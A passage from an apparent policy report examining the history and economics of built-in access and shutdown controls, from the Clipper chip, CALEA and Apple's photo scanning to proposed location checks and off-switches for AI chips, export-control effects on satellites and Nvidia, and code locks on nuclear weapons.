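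The computer split the 80-bit key into two components using exclusive-or, a rule that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key is 1011 and the first component is a random string, 0110. The second component must then be 1101, because combining 0110 with 1101 gives 1011. Either component alone is compatible with every possible key, so an agent acting alone learned nothing about the key. If each agent had instead held half of the key, a corrupt agent would have had to guess only the other 40 bits, about a trillion possibilities.

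Splitting the keys protected them in storage, but not after the police had used them. A unit key could unlock every call from that device, including calls outside the dates of the court order. A caller's privacy therefore depended on people following a procedure that required the police to erase the key when their authority ended and send both agents confirmation.

### What Blaze found

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined how the system made people send the access field. The NSA had given him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed to let him publish his results.

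He found that the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained the right serial number or a usable copy of the session key. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so someone who tried enough false fields would eventually find one that passed. Two people could then use the NSA's cipher while transmitting a field that was useless to the police.

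The search took too long for a phone call. Blaze's draft put it at 28 minutes, and Denning and Smid estimated 42. AT&T's device timed out well before that, so the method was mainly a threat to e-mail. Denning and Smid added that later cards could lock after too many failed attempts. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a different encryption device. That was a reasonable answer to Blaze, but in giving it NIST also conceded that a voluntary chip would mostly catch criminals who had not thought about avoiding wiretaps.

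The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users block police access to their messages. He stated that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic, so Clipper is weak evidence that attackers will exploit access built for the state. Modern accounts often misreport this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes location checks on AI chips, writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor".

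### Opposition, sales and abandonment

In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994, two-thirds said the privacy of phone calls was more important than the police's ability to tap them. After the pollsters described the Clipper chip, 80% opposed it, according to *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper* (McCandlish, 1994). Their description may have affected the answers. An online petition against Clipper collected more than 47,000 signatures, making it the largest electronic petition up to that time (*Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*). EPIC, an American privacy group, lists other critics, including leading cryptographers and a federal advisory board on computer security.

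Few people bought the chip. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, at a price of more than $1,000. According to Blaze's photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government had planned in early 1993 to buy 9,000 of the devices and ended up as the only major customer. Buyers who wanted secrecy had little reason to pay for a device when someone else held a key to it, particularly as free encryption software was spreading.

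EFF, an American digital-rights group, considers the Clipper proposal dead by 1996, but the policy behind it lasted longer. In July 1996 the administration proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys instead of government agencies. Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the debate, including former officials, campaigners and executives, and concluded that the policy ended around late 1997. Most of them thought the decisive argument was the industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products that the US government had a key to. None named Blaze's discovery as the main cause.

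Eleven people's recollections after more than 20 years are not conclusive, and one of the eleven, a former NSA official, gave more weight to court rulings and public anger. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, doubted that privacy groups could have won alone. He considered them formidable with the technology industry on their side and much less so without it.

### Why the wiretap law passed

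In October 1994, during the Clipper dispute, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) without a roll-call vote in either chamber. It required telephone companies to build their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order.

| | Clipper | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Who had to change something | Makers and buyers of encryption devices | Telephone companies |
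| What the police gained | A way to decrypt calls | Reliable delivery of calls they could already tap |
| Who opened the access | The police, with components from two agencies | An employee of the telephone company |
| Who paid | The buyer | Telephone companies, with up to $500 million from the government for older equipment |

CALEA was easier to accept, although it was the stricter measure. The police had tapped phones with the companies' help for decades, so supporters could present the law as a way to keep wiretaps possible on digital networks. The law changed nothing in the customer's home. It applied to a small number of regulated firms that already dealt with the government, and it offered them money.

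Congress also exempted the companies most likely to oppose the law. The law did not cover e-mail and other information services. It required a telephone company to decrypt a message only if the company had supplied the encryption and still had the information needed to decrypt it. It also barred the police from dictating how companies designed their equipment.

Not all of those limits lasted. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in 2006. People who fear that a narrow control will grow can cite this example, although the exemption for customers' own encryption has survived.

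### What the access cost in security

The best evidence for the backdoor objection comes from telephone networks like those that CALEA covers. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes how unknown attackers tapped the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. They used wiretapping functions in a Vodafone Greece switch. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that Vodafone had not bought the system for managing legal wiretaps, but the functions had arrived with a software upgrade, and the attackers turned them on.

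Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA examined telephone switches with government-required wiretap access, it found security faults in every one submitted for testing.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had entered the networks of several American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. American officials blamed Salt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese government. China denies involvement. The following month the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance requests.

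The surveillance information could be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching. But CALEA does not account for the whole breach. In August 2025 American and allied agencies said that the hackers had typically entered networks through known flaws in routers and other equipment, and carriers would have held call records without any wiretap law. They would also have held some information about wiretaps, since courts were ordering wiretaps long before CALEA passed in 1994. The intrusions are stronger evidence that wiretap systems attract spies, and that carriers failed to protect those systems, than that the hackers used them to get in.

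The government's response was awkward for supporters of state access. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which even the company carrying them cannot read. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of leadership.

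### *Keys under Doormats*

*Keys under Doormats* answered a new round of demands for access. In 2014 and 2015, James Comey, director of the FBI, and David Cameron, British prime minister, called for companies to be able to open encrypted messages and devices when the authorities had a warrant. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze, replied in it that nobody knew how to do this safely. They did not dispute that the police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance.

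One of their arguments was that giving the police access to old messages would mean keeping keys that many modern services now delete. These services use a new key for each exchange and delete it immediately afterwards, a practice called forward secrecy, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. If somebody keeps a key so that the police can read those messages, a thief who steals it can read them too.

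Another argument was that built-in access would make systems more complex. Every new feature can interact with others and create faults, and hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have had to add this one. The police would also have used it secretly, making it harder to test.

Abelson and colleagues also warned that the keys would become a concentrated target. Security engineers normally keep such secrets offline or divide them among several people, but this slows access, and the police wanted it quickly. Clipper's managers had faced the same pressure. In the early version, officers carried key components on floppy disks, but the planned final version would send the components electronically so that an agent could decrypt a call within two hours.

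Built-in access also raises the question of who would hold the decryption keys when several governments want access. A messaging company with users in America and China might have to give keys to both countries. Abelson and colleagues doubted that the two governments could agree on a single keyholder, or on whether each could act without the other.

The usual reply is that criminals benefit from strong encryption too. Experience after Clipper suggested that the danger was smaller than the FBI had feared. In 1992 one of its units predicted that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but this did not happen. Blaze notes that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But those figures are old, and ordinary phones and messaging apps have since made strong encryption routine.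 Baker maintains that the NSA was right about criminal and terrorist misuse, and that the worst consequences have yet to come.

The technical arguments in *Keys under Doormats* are strongest when the state wants to read something. They apply less directly to a control that reveals one limited fact. Apple's experience shows how people may react to such a control.

### Apple's photo-scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check for known images of child sexual abuse as users uploaded photos to iCloud, its storage service. No law required this. The check would have worked as follows:

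1. Child-safety organisations gave Apple hashes, short codes calculated from known abuse images, and Apple put a scrambled list of them on every phone.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone calculated its hash and compared it with the list. Neither the phone nor the user learned the result.
3. The phone attached an encrypted voucher to the photo, containing the result.
4. Each match gave Apple one share of a key. Apple needed about 30 shares before it could open any of the matching vouchers.
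5. An Apple employee then looked at the suspect images and, if they were illegal, reported the account to the American clearing house for such cases.

Under this design, Apple would have learned nothing about the photos of someone with no matches, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. But the check would have searched the photos of everyone who used the service, while Clipper's keys were for use against a suspect after a court order.

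Users could not tell whether a hash on Apple's list came from an abuse image or a protest poster, so a government could press Apple to add political material without users noticing. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries. Critics replied that a promise is easier to change than a technical limit. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had made unrelated images that produced the same hash. Apple said a second check on its servers would catch such false matches.

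More than 90 organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple paused it in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it said that scanning everyone's stored photos would have given thieves new ways to steal data and could have led to demands for wider surveillance. Jarvis and Martin likewise attribute the failure of such schemes to civil-rights protests and to companies' worries about vulnerabilities and abuse.

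A guarantee processor on an AI chip would raise a similar problem. Its certificates need not reveal the owner's work, but the processor would check compliance with whatever rules its controllers installed.

### China's complaint about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, with reduced performance to comply with American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet there, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the regulator was concerned about "tracking and positioning". The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely, but published no technical evidence with the claim.

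The suspicion had an obvious source in Congress, where the Chip Security Act had been pending since May. Bill Foster had also told reporters about his plan for tracking and a start-up lock. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave its officials a reason to cast doubt on Nvidia's. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The trackers were separate from the chips, but they made the Chinese complaint seem less far-fetched.

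Nvidia replied with a blog post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Reber denied that the chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and urged American policymakers not to require them. He argued that a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw and would help hackers, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

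Reber's argument is sound for a remote off-switch, since a single fault or stolen key could affect many machines. His examples of graphics processors in medical scanners, casino machines and game consoles are less relevant, because the Chip Security Act covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

He also distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature that lets owners find or wipe a lost phone. Supporters of the act have cited that distinction against Nvidia, because a location check can be software. But a check that the law requires is not optional, and Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence is not optional in practice for the foreign neoclouds that will have to accept it to get chips.

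### What a timed reply gives away

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to critics that a timed reply shows only that a chip is within about 50 miles of a given place. It adds that the software could not read the owner's data, see which models the chip was training or slow the chip down, and that the chip would keep working if moved. Companies would hold the results and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion.

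These points remove most of the privacy objection, at least for individuals, who seldom own data-centre chips. Firms and governments would still reveal roughly how much computing power they have in an area, because a verifier that can only locate each chip to within fifty miles can still count replies from 50,000 chips there. Anyone who obtained several months of these records could track the growth of a company's or a foreign military's computing power.

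The Action Fund replies that chip operators already collect far more revealing data, such as power use, which can show when a developer is training a model. The comparison is only partly fair, because operators measure their power use for their own purposes, whereas a location check sends its result to someone else. Leaving the records with companies doesn't make them safe either, since Salt Typhoon broke into telecom companies.

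Critics also expect attackers to exploit the check itself. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that chips with location beacons or "call home" features would invite attack and could broadcast sensitive locations. A timed reply needs no beacon or satellite receiver, but it needs software that answers network messages, and any such software may have flaws. The Action Fund points out that AI chips already have secure channels for attestation. Using them would add some risk, but less than building new ones.

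The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that American agencies and armed forces buy the same chips, so a flaw in the check could expose them too. The act exempts chips inside the United States, and Nvidia could leave the feature out of the firmware it supplies there. If it instead shipped one version everywhere and switched the check off for chips in the United States, attackers might still be able to exploit it, as they did in the Greek case.

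An attacker could gain little from the timing process alone. Someone who stole a chip's private key could deceive the American government about where the chip was, but could not use the key to read the owner's data or stop the chip. As with Blaze's discovery, the harm would fall on the state that wanted the control.

### What a remote off-switch changes

The backdoor objection applies fully to a remote off-switch, even if the switch reveals nothing private. The switch is built to stop a chip, so an attacker who gains control of it can stop the chip without finding another flaw.

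| Objection | Timed location check | Remote off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals private facts | Partly: a rough position and the number of chips in an area | Not by itself |
| An attacker could stop the chip | Only through a separate software flaw | Yes, by capturing the switch |
| An attacker could read the owner's data | Only through a separate software flaw | Only through a separate software flaw |
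| A foreign government could lose the use of its chips | No, although a failed check could affect later sales | Yes |

The damage a stolen signing key could do also depends on the kind of switch. If a chip stops when it receives a signed command, a thief with the key can stop every chip that accepts it. If a chip stops when its usage licence expires, a thief with the key can only issue more licences, which would help smugglers but wouldn't harm lawful owners. To stop those chips, an attacker would have to prevent owners from renewing their licences, for example by disabling the regulator's servers until the current ones ran out.

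The Action Fund says that the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, although the act merely does not require them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate version directed officials to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A foreign buyer could reasonably read that as preparation for an off-switch.

### Who holds the keys

The escrow agents for the Clipper chip held keys that could decrypt people's calls. The verifier in a timed location check holds only the chip's public key, which cannot be used to decrypt anything or issue commands. The check therefore mostly avoids creating a central target for attackers, although the location records could still be one.

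The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is a greater concern, because whoever controls it could sign an update that adds an off-switch to a chip that had none. That risk exists whether or not Congress requires a location check. Today an owner who distrusts an update can often decline it, but a mandate that made owners install updates to keep passing the check would weaken that protection.

It is unclear whether Washington could force Nvidia to sign such an update. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to a terrorist. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after reportedly getting into the phone with another company's help, so the court never settled the question. A foreign government deciding whether to trust an American chip has to consider that the manufacturer might lose a similar case or not resist at all.

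Sharing control of the keys could reassure foreign buyers. Baker suggested that Clipper's designers might have answered foreign customers' concerns by letting Turkish courts, for example, control the keys for products sold in Turkey, with the keys kept in that country. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an off-switch that needed signatures from both the American government and the buyer's government. This would protect a buyer from the American government acting alone, but the switch would be useless whenever the buyer's government was helping to divert the chips.

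## Costs, competition and who gains: the economic objection

The economic objection to built-in controls rests largely on the possibility that foreign buyers who distrust American chips will buy from another country instead. It also covers the costs of designing a control, running it and proving compliance.

### What a control costs

Most published figures for AI chips come from researchers and officials, not manufacturers. The table gives the best available figure for each kind of cost. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, published Avellar and Grunewald's comparison of inspection methods.

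| Cost | Best available figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and running a location check | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | IAPS, cited by Transformer |
| Chip area for an embedded off-switch | About 0.5% of an H100's transistors | Petrie |
| Lost performance from a fingerprint check | 2.9 seconds per run | Tee and Happel |
| Compliance staff | $2.4 million a year for BIS; no comparable figure for exporters | Congressional Budget Office |
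| Delay while a maker redesigns a chip | Two to three years | Critics of the Chip Security Act, cited by Transformer |
| Sales lost to distrust | No reliable estimate for AI chips | |

Engineering seems to be a minor cost for a location check. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an even lower total, under $1 million to set up a software check and maintain it for several years. The servers probably account for the difference. When researchers tested a check on an H100, they used Google's existing cloud servers, so a verifier might not need hundreds of its own. Even at the top of the range, a maker that exported a million chips a year would pay about $13.50 a chip in the first year, and these chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars. A chip that ran one fingerprint check a day would lose only about 0.003% of its working time.

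Delay could cost far more. IAPS thinks a firmware check could be ready in six months, so the longer wait applies to controls that need new circuits. But even a short wait would be expensive if a chipmaker had to stop exporting in the meantime. Nvidia's sales of less-advanced chips to the China region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Losing a market that size for a month would cut revenue by about $800 million.

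Transformer concludes that Nvidia feared losing the trust of overseas customers. The company's lobbying spending also suggests that engineering cost was not its main worry. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a different chip bill. If Banks is right, that campaign cost at least five times the estimated cost of the firmware.

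### When buyers switch

Buyer substitution happens when a mandate in one country pushes customers towards suppliers in another. A buyer weighs the advantages of the controlled product against the trouble and risk that the control adds. Suppose an American chip is worth $10,000 more to a data centre owner than the best alternative at the same price. If the owner would pay $3,000 to avoid the risk of American interference, the American chip is still the better purchase. But if a rival improves its chip until the American advantage is only $2,000, the owner will buy the rival's chip instead.

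Losing a sale also weakens the control, because it no longer covers that buyer. Buyers who intend to break the rules have the most reason to leave. The American government may also lose information. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) warned that when foreign buyers avoid American parts, the government learns less about what other countries are building.

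Buyers may also worry that stricter controls will follow. Infobae reports that Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. A foreign data centre operator that can accept a location check might still avoid American chips because it expects Congress to require a licence check too.

### American satellites under arms-export rules

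The best-documented case of buyers switching suppliers involves communications satellites. If a foreign-made satellite contained an American part, no one could re-export it without American permission. This rule was a licensing requirement, not a built-in control, but it stayed with the product after the sale.

The United States had treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the time since 1976, but moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1996. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped investigate Chinese launch failures, and officials feared that their advice would improve China's missiles. Congress responded by returning satellites to the State Department's arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from 1999. European manufacturers began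 advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no controlled American parts.

American makers' share of the market then fell steeply. The Los Angeles Times reported the industry's alarm as early as 2000, in *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls*, and the Bureau of Industry and Security examined the issue in its *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Other figures come from The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* and from Breaking Defense. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, followed the market for longer and disputes the usual explanation for the decline.

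| Source | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite Industry Association, in the Los Angeles Times | 75% | 45% in late 2000 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% in 1996–1998 | 41% in 2002–2005 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% by the mid-2000s |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, in Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
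| Satellite Industry Association data, in Hoffner | | 69% in 2013, still under ITAR |

The figures don't all measure the same market. BIS counts revenue from building satellites, for example, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies refers to "space commerce" in general.

#### The case that the rules drove buyers away

Several customers did switch suppliers. The Space Review reports that Arabsat, a satellite operator that usually bought from Lockheed Martin, gave two contracts to the European firm Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared that American export rules would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium after tiring of the paperwork. Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules after 1999 and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. The market share of Alcatel, which marketed the ITAR-free satellites, rose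 from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

American suppliers described the same reaction when BIS surveyed 3,780 organisations in the space industry, 995 of which exported. In the survey, 257 organisations said export controls had led foreign customers to design out American products or avoid buying them, and 336 said they had themselves avoided exporting goods covered by ITAR. One company called itself "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. Others said customers were surprised to have to wait up to six months longer for a licence.

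Estimates of lost sales vary widely. An earlier BIS study put them at an average of $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006, which Hoffner notes was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated losses of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year. Both figures depend on information from companies that wanted looser rules.

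#### The case that something else did

Hoffner argues that the studies' data end too soon. The American share was nearly back to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, a year before the rules changed. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order. Many satellites counted in the good years of 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The first ITAR-free satellite entered the revenue figures only in April 2005, so ITAR-free satellites can hardly explain a fall that had begun by 2000.

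The collapse of the dot-com boom is a likelier cause of much of the decline. It bankrupted American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. Europe and China were also building up their own space industries for military and economic reasons. The most profitable of the supposedly ITAR-free models, the Spacebus 4000 from Alcatel's successor Thales, turned out to contain controlled American parts whose suppliers had not obtained licences. By 2013 Thales had dropped the whole line.

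American firms probably lost some orders because of the rules, since particular buyers gave the rules as their reason, but the market-share figures can't show how many. American makers might have done even better in 2013 without the rules. Still, the recovery counts against the strongest version of the objection. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the former export-control official William Reinsch described the lost market share as "permanently lost", but by Hoffner's figures the industry had already won most of it back.

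In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that treating ordinary satellites as munitions brought no noticeable security benefit, because foreign suppliers sold equivalents. This objection to the rules doesn't depend on the share data. Most commercial satellites stopped being subject to ITAR in 2014, although Congress kept the ban on selling them to China.

### Nvidia's losses in China

Nvidia's recent losses in China look like buyer substitution on a much larger scale. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. That left Nvidia with 34% of the market and Huawei with 28%, as TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei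 reaches 28%* (2026) reports. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% before the export controls.

Built-in controls had little to do with this, since no American law required them during those six months. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the change to Washington's restrictions on powerful chips, Beijing's promotion of Chinese ones, and the approval that Chinese companies need before importing even the permitted Nvidia models. According to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026), American export controls first held up sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, and by the time Trump agreed to allow the sales, Beijing was steering companies towards domestic suppliers.

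In early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia has since said it no longer sells them under licence. Exame reports that Alibaba ordered Nvidia chips while renting out its own, so private demand had not disappeared. Beijing's suspicions about the H20 may have played a part, but the shipment figures don't distinguish their effect from that of its wish to support Chinese industry.

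The figures are uncertain. Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China* notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted, or whether it included B200s and B300s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China but smugglers have brought in. The total is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's August statement, cited by The Standard, that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero.

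The sales bans may make future built-in controls riskier. Huawei nearly doubled its shipments in a year, and as its chips improve, buyers in other countries will have an alternative to controlled American ones. For now, Chinese chips are only a partial substitute. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips, then run it on Chinese processors to answer some of its customers' questions.

### Buyers outside China

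Buyers outside China would provide a better test, because many of them can legally choose Nvidia. Kellerman argues that tracking would shift power to the United States and give Europe another reason to develop its own chips. The EU committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but estimates put it on course for only 11.7%. Even if European buyers distrust American chips, they may have little else to buy.

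Nvidia's new rule for foreign neoclouds will provide some evidence of whether tracking puts customers off. The rule exempts buyers who keep chips for their own use, so analysts could compare orders from the two groups. A fall only among neoclouds would suggest that tracking does deter customers. The comparison would have to leave out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Commerce Department tightened licensing there in the same month.

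### Why a company might want a mandate

A company that dislikes a control may still prefer a law that requires every company to adopt it over adopting it alone. Suppose two chipmakers, A and B, each earn $10 million a year without location checks. Including the checks costs a company $2 million. If only one company includes them, customers who dislike tracking switch to its rival, taking $3 million of profit with them. If both include them, the government opens an export market worth $4 million to each. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

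| | B includes the check | B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **A includes the check** | 12, 12 | 5, 13 |
| **A leaves it out** | 13, 5 | 10, 10 |

A earns more by leaving the check out, whether B includes it (13 instead of 12) or not (10 instead of 5). B faces the same choice, so neither includes it and both earn 10. A mandate that bound both companies would raise each company's profit to 12.

The export market in this example is what supporters of the Chip Security Act promise. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too". The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, also argued in 2025 that confidence in where chips go would let the United States export more of them.

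If no market opens, both companies earn 8 under a mandate, which is less than they would earn without one. But a company that has to include the check anyway, perhaps because of political pressure, would still prefer that its rival had to include it too, since it would then earn 8 instead of 5. Nvidia may now be in this position. It has decided to require tracking by foreign neoclouds, so it could gain if the law made AMD and other competitors do the same. The scandal over Huang is a simpler explanation for Nvidia's softer position on regulation, though both explanations could be true.

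#### When the argument fails

The argument fails if foreign rivals can take enough business. Suppose a third chipmaker, not subject to the law, takes more than $2 million of profit from each of the other two. Each would then earn less than the $10 million it would make without the mandate. American satellite makers faced this problem because no other country treated all commercial satellites as munitions. In Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008), an industry executive asked for "a level playing field" with foreign competitors who could use cheap Chinese rockets. He wanted Washington to relax its rules because it could not make European governments copy them.

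Open-weight models create a similar problem for watermarks and filters. A mandate may bind the company that published a model, but downloaded copies without these controls still compete with services that comply.

The bargain can also fail if enforcement is unequal. If A complies, B gains $1 million by cheating, so the expected penalty must exceed $1 million to deter it. But A would lose $5 million by complying alone, so if it suspects that B will cheat, only an expected penalty above $5 million would make compliance worthwhile. A regulator that caught one violation in ten would then need fines of more than $50 million, five times each company's original profit. A smaller fine might be enough if each company trusted the other to comply, which is one reason they may care about inspections of their rivals.

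### Large companies and sellers of tracking tools

Fixed costs favour large companies. The location check that would cost $13.50 a chip for a maker exporting a million chips would cost $1,350 a chip for one exporting 10,000. The gap would narrow if makers shared servers, or if the Commerce Department let small makers rely on audits.

Complex rules also impose a fixed cost. In the BIS survey, a small space company said that understanding ITAR took more effort than the possible sales were worth. Of 227 organisations that did not export but asked for help with licensing, 79% were small or very small. But even a large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not tell whether the rules covered them.

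Nvidia has less reason than most companies to fear the fixed costs, but it resisted tracking for more than a year because it has the most foreign sales to lose. Large American cloud companies have a clearer advantage. The July 2025 draft held by the House Rules Committee let companies with American headquarters confirm in writing that they still controlled their own chips. Even under the looser June 2026 text, a Malaysian data centre might face audits or pings while an American competitor in Malaysia could give written confirmation instead.

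Companies that sell tracking tools would gain new customers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of companies specialising in tracking shipments of sensitive technology backed the Chip Security Act in June 2026. GeoComply, which sells location checks to heavily regulated industries, had already campaigned for it. In February the company published a paper, *The Chip Security Act*, with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. According to the paper, location verification would probably be the main way to comply. As a precedent, it cites the American sanctions rules that lead online financial services to check where their users are.

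There is reason to be careful with GeoComply's prediction that pings would become the standard method, since the choice between pings and audits could determine how much business the company wins. That interest doesn't make its technical claims wrong, and independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about cost.

Chinese chipmakers could also gain, without lobbying for anything. Every foreign buyer who rejects a controlled American chip is a potential customer for Huawei.

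### What size thresholds do for small developers

Legislatures can protect small developers by exempting them. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million from a covered system. If a shutdown capability cost $5 million a year to maintain, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer at that threshold but half the revenue of one earning $10 million.

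A threshold can also discourage growth, because a company that crosses it takes on the whole cost at once. At a threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $5 million cost is 1% of revenue, and few developers would turn away customers to avoid it. If the threshold were $20 million, the same cost would take a quarter of revenue, and a developer might well hold back sales or split its product between two companies.

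The Chip Security Act exempts chips by type and location, not by the size of their maker. A start-up exporting its first data-centre chip would have the same basic duty as Nvidia, unless the Commerce Secretary chose to lighten it.

A control can affect small developers even when the law exempts them. Many build their products on a large company's model, so they may pay for its compliance through higher prices, and their own services could stop if the government ordered the model shut down. Those that train their own models might benefit, because customers who dislike the control could move to them. But if an exempt model were as dangerous as the covered ones, customers moving to it would weaken the control, just as they would by switching to a foreign supplier.

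## Design features that make a control acceptable

People often object to particular details of a built-in control rather than to the whole idea. American drivers disconnected the starter lock of 1974 but put up with a buzzer. Telephone companies complied with a wiretap law in the same years that customers refused to buy the Clipper chip. A designer who knows which detail people object to can sometimes change it, though the change may let more offenders through. The code locks on American nuclear weapons, the anti-theft lock on mobile phones and the V-chip in television sets all involved this kind of trade-off.

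### Code locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at NATO bases across Europe, many of them ready for allied aircraft to carry, although American law did not allow it to hand them over. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases and found that the United States often had little real control over the weapons. At one German airfield, an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons stood ready to take off with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only visible American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

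Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, proposed putting a coded switch inside each weapon so that someone who seized it could not detonate it. The device became known as a permissive action link, or PAL. To open an early version, two people connected a decoder to the weapon and entered a four-digit code, of which each knew only two digits. After they entered the correct code, the switch took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

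The armed services opposed the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that a device "hurried through" could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code, or cut its communications, troops would have weapons they could not use. This fear was reasonable, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

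Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, answered the objection by advising that any level of command could hold the code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes his advice. In an emergency, headquarters could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, making the weapon as ready for use as it would be without the lock. Releasing the code would also remove most of the protection the lock added, so commanders could not have full readiness and full control at the same time.

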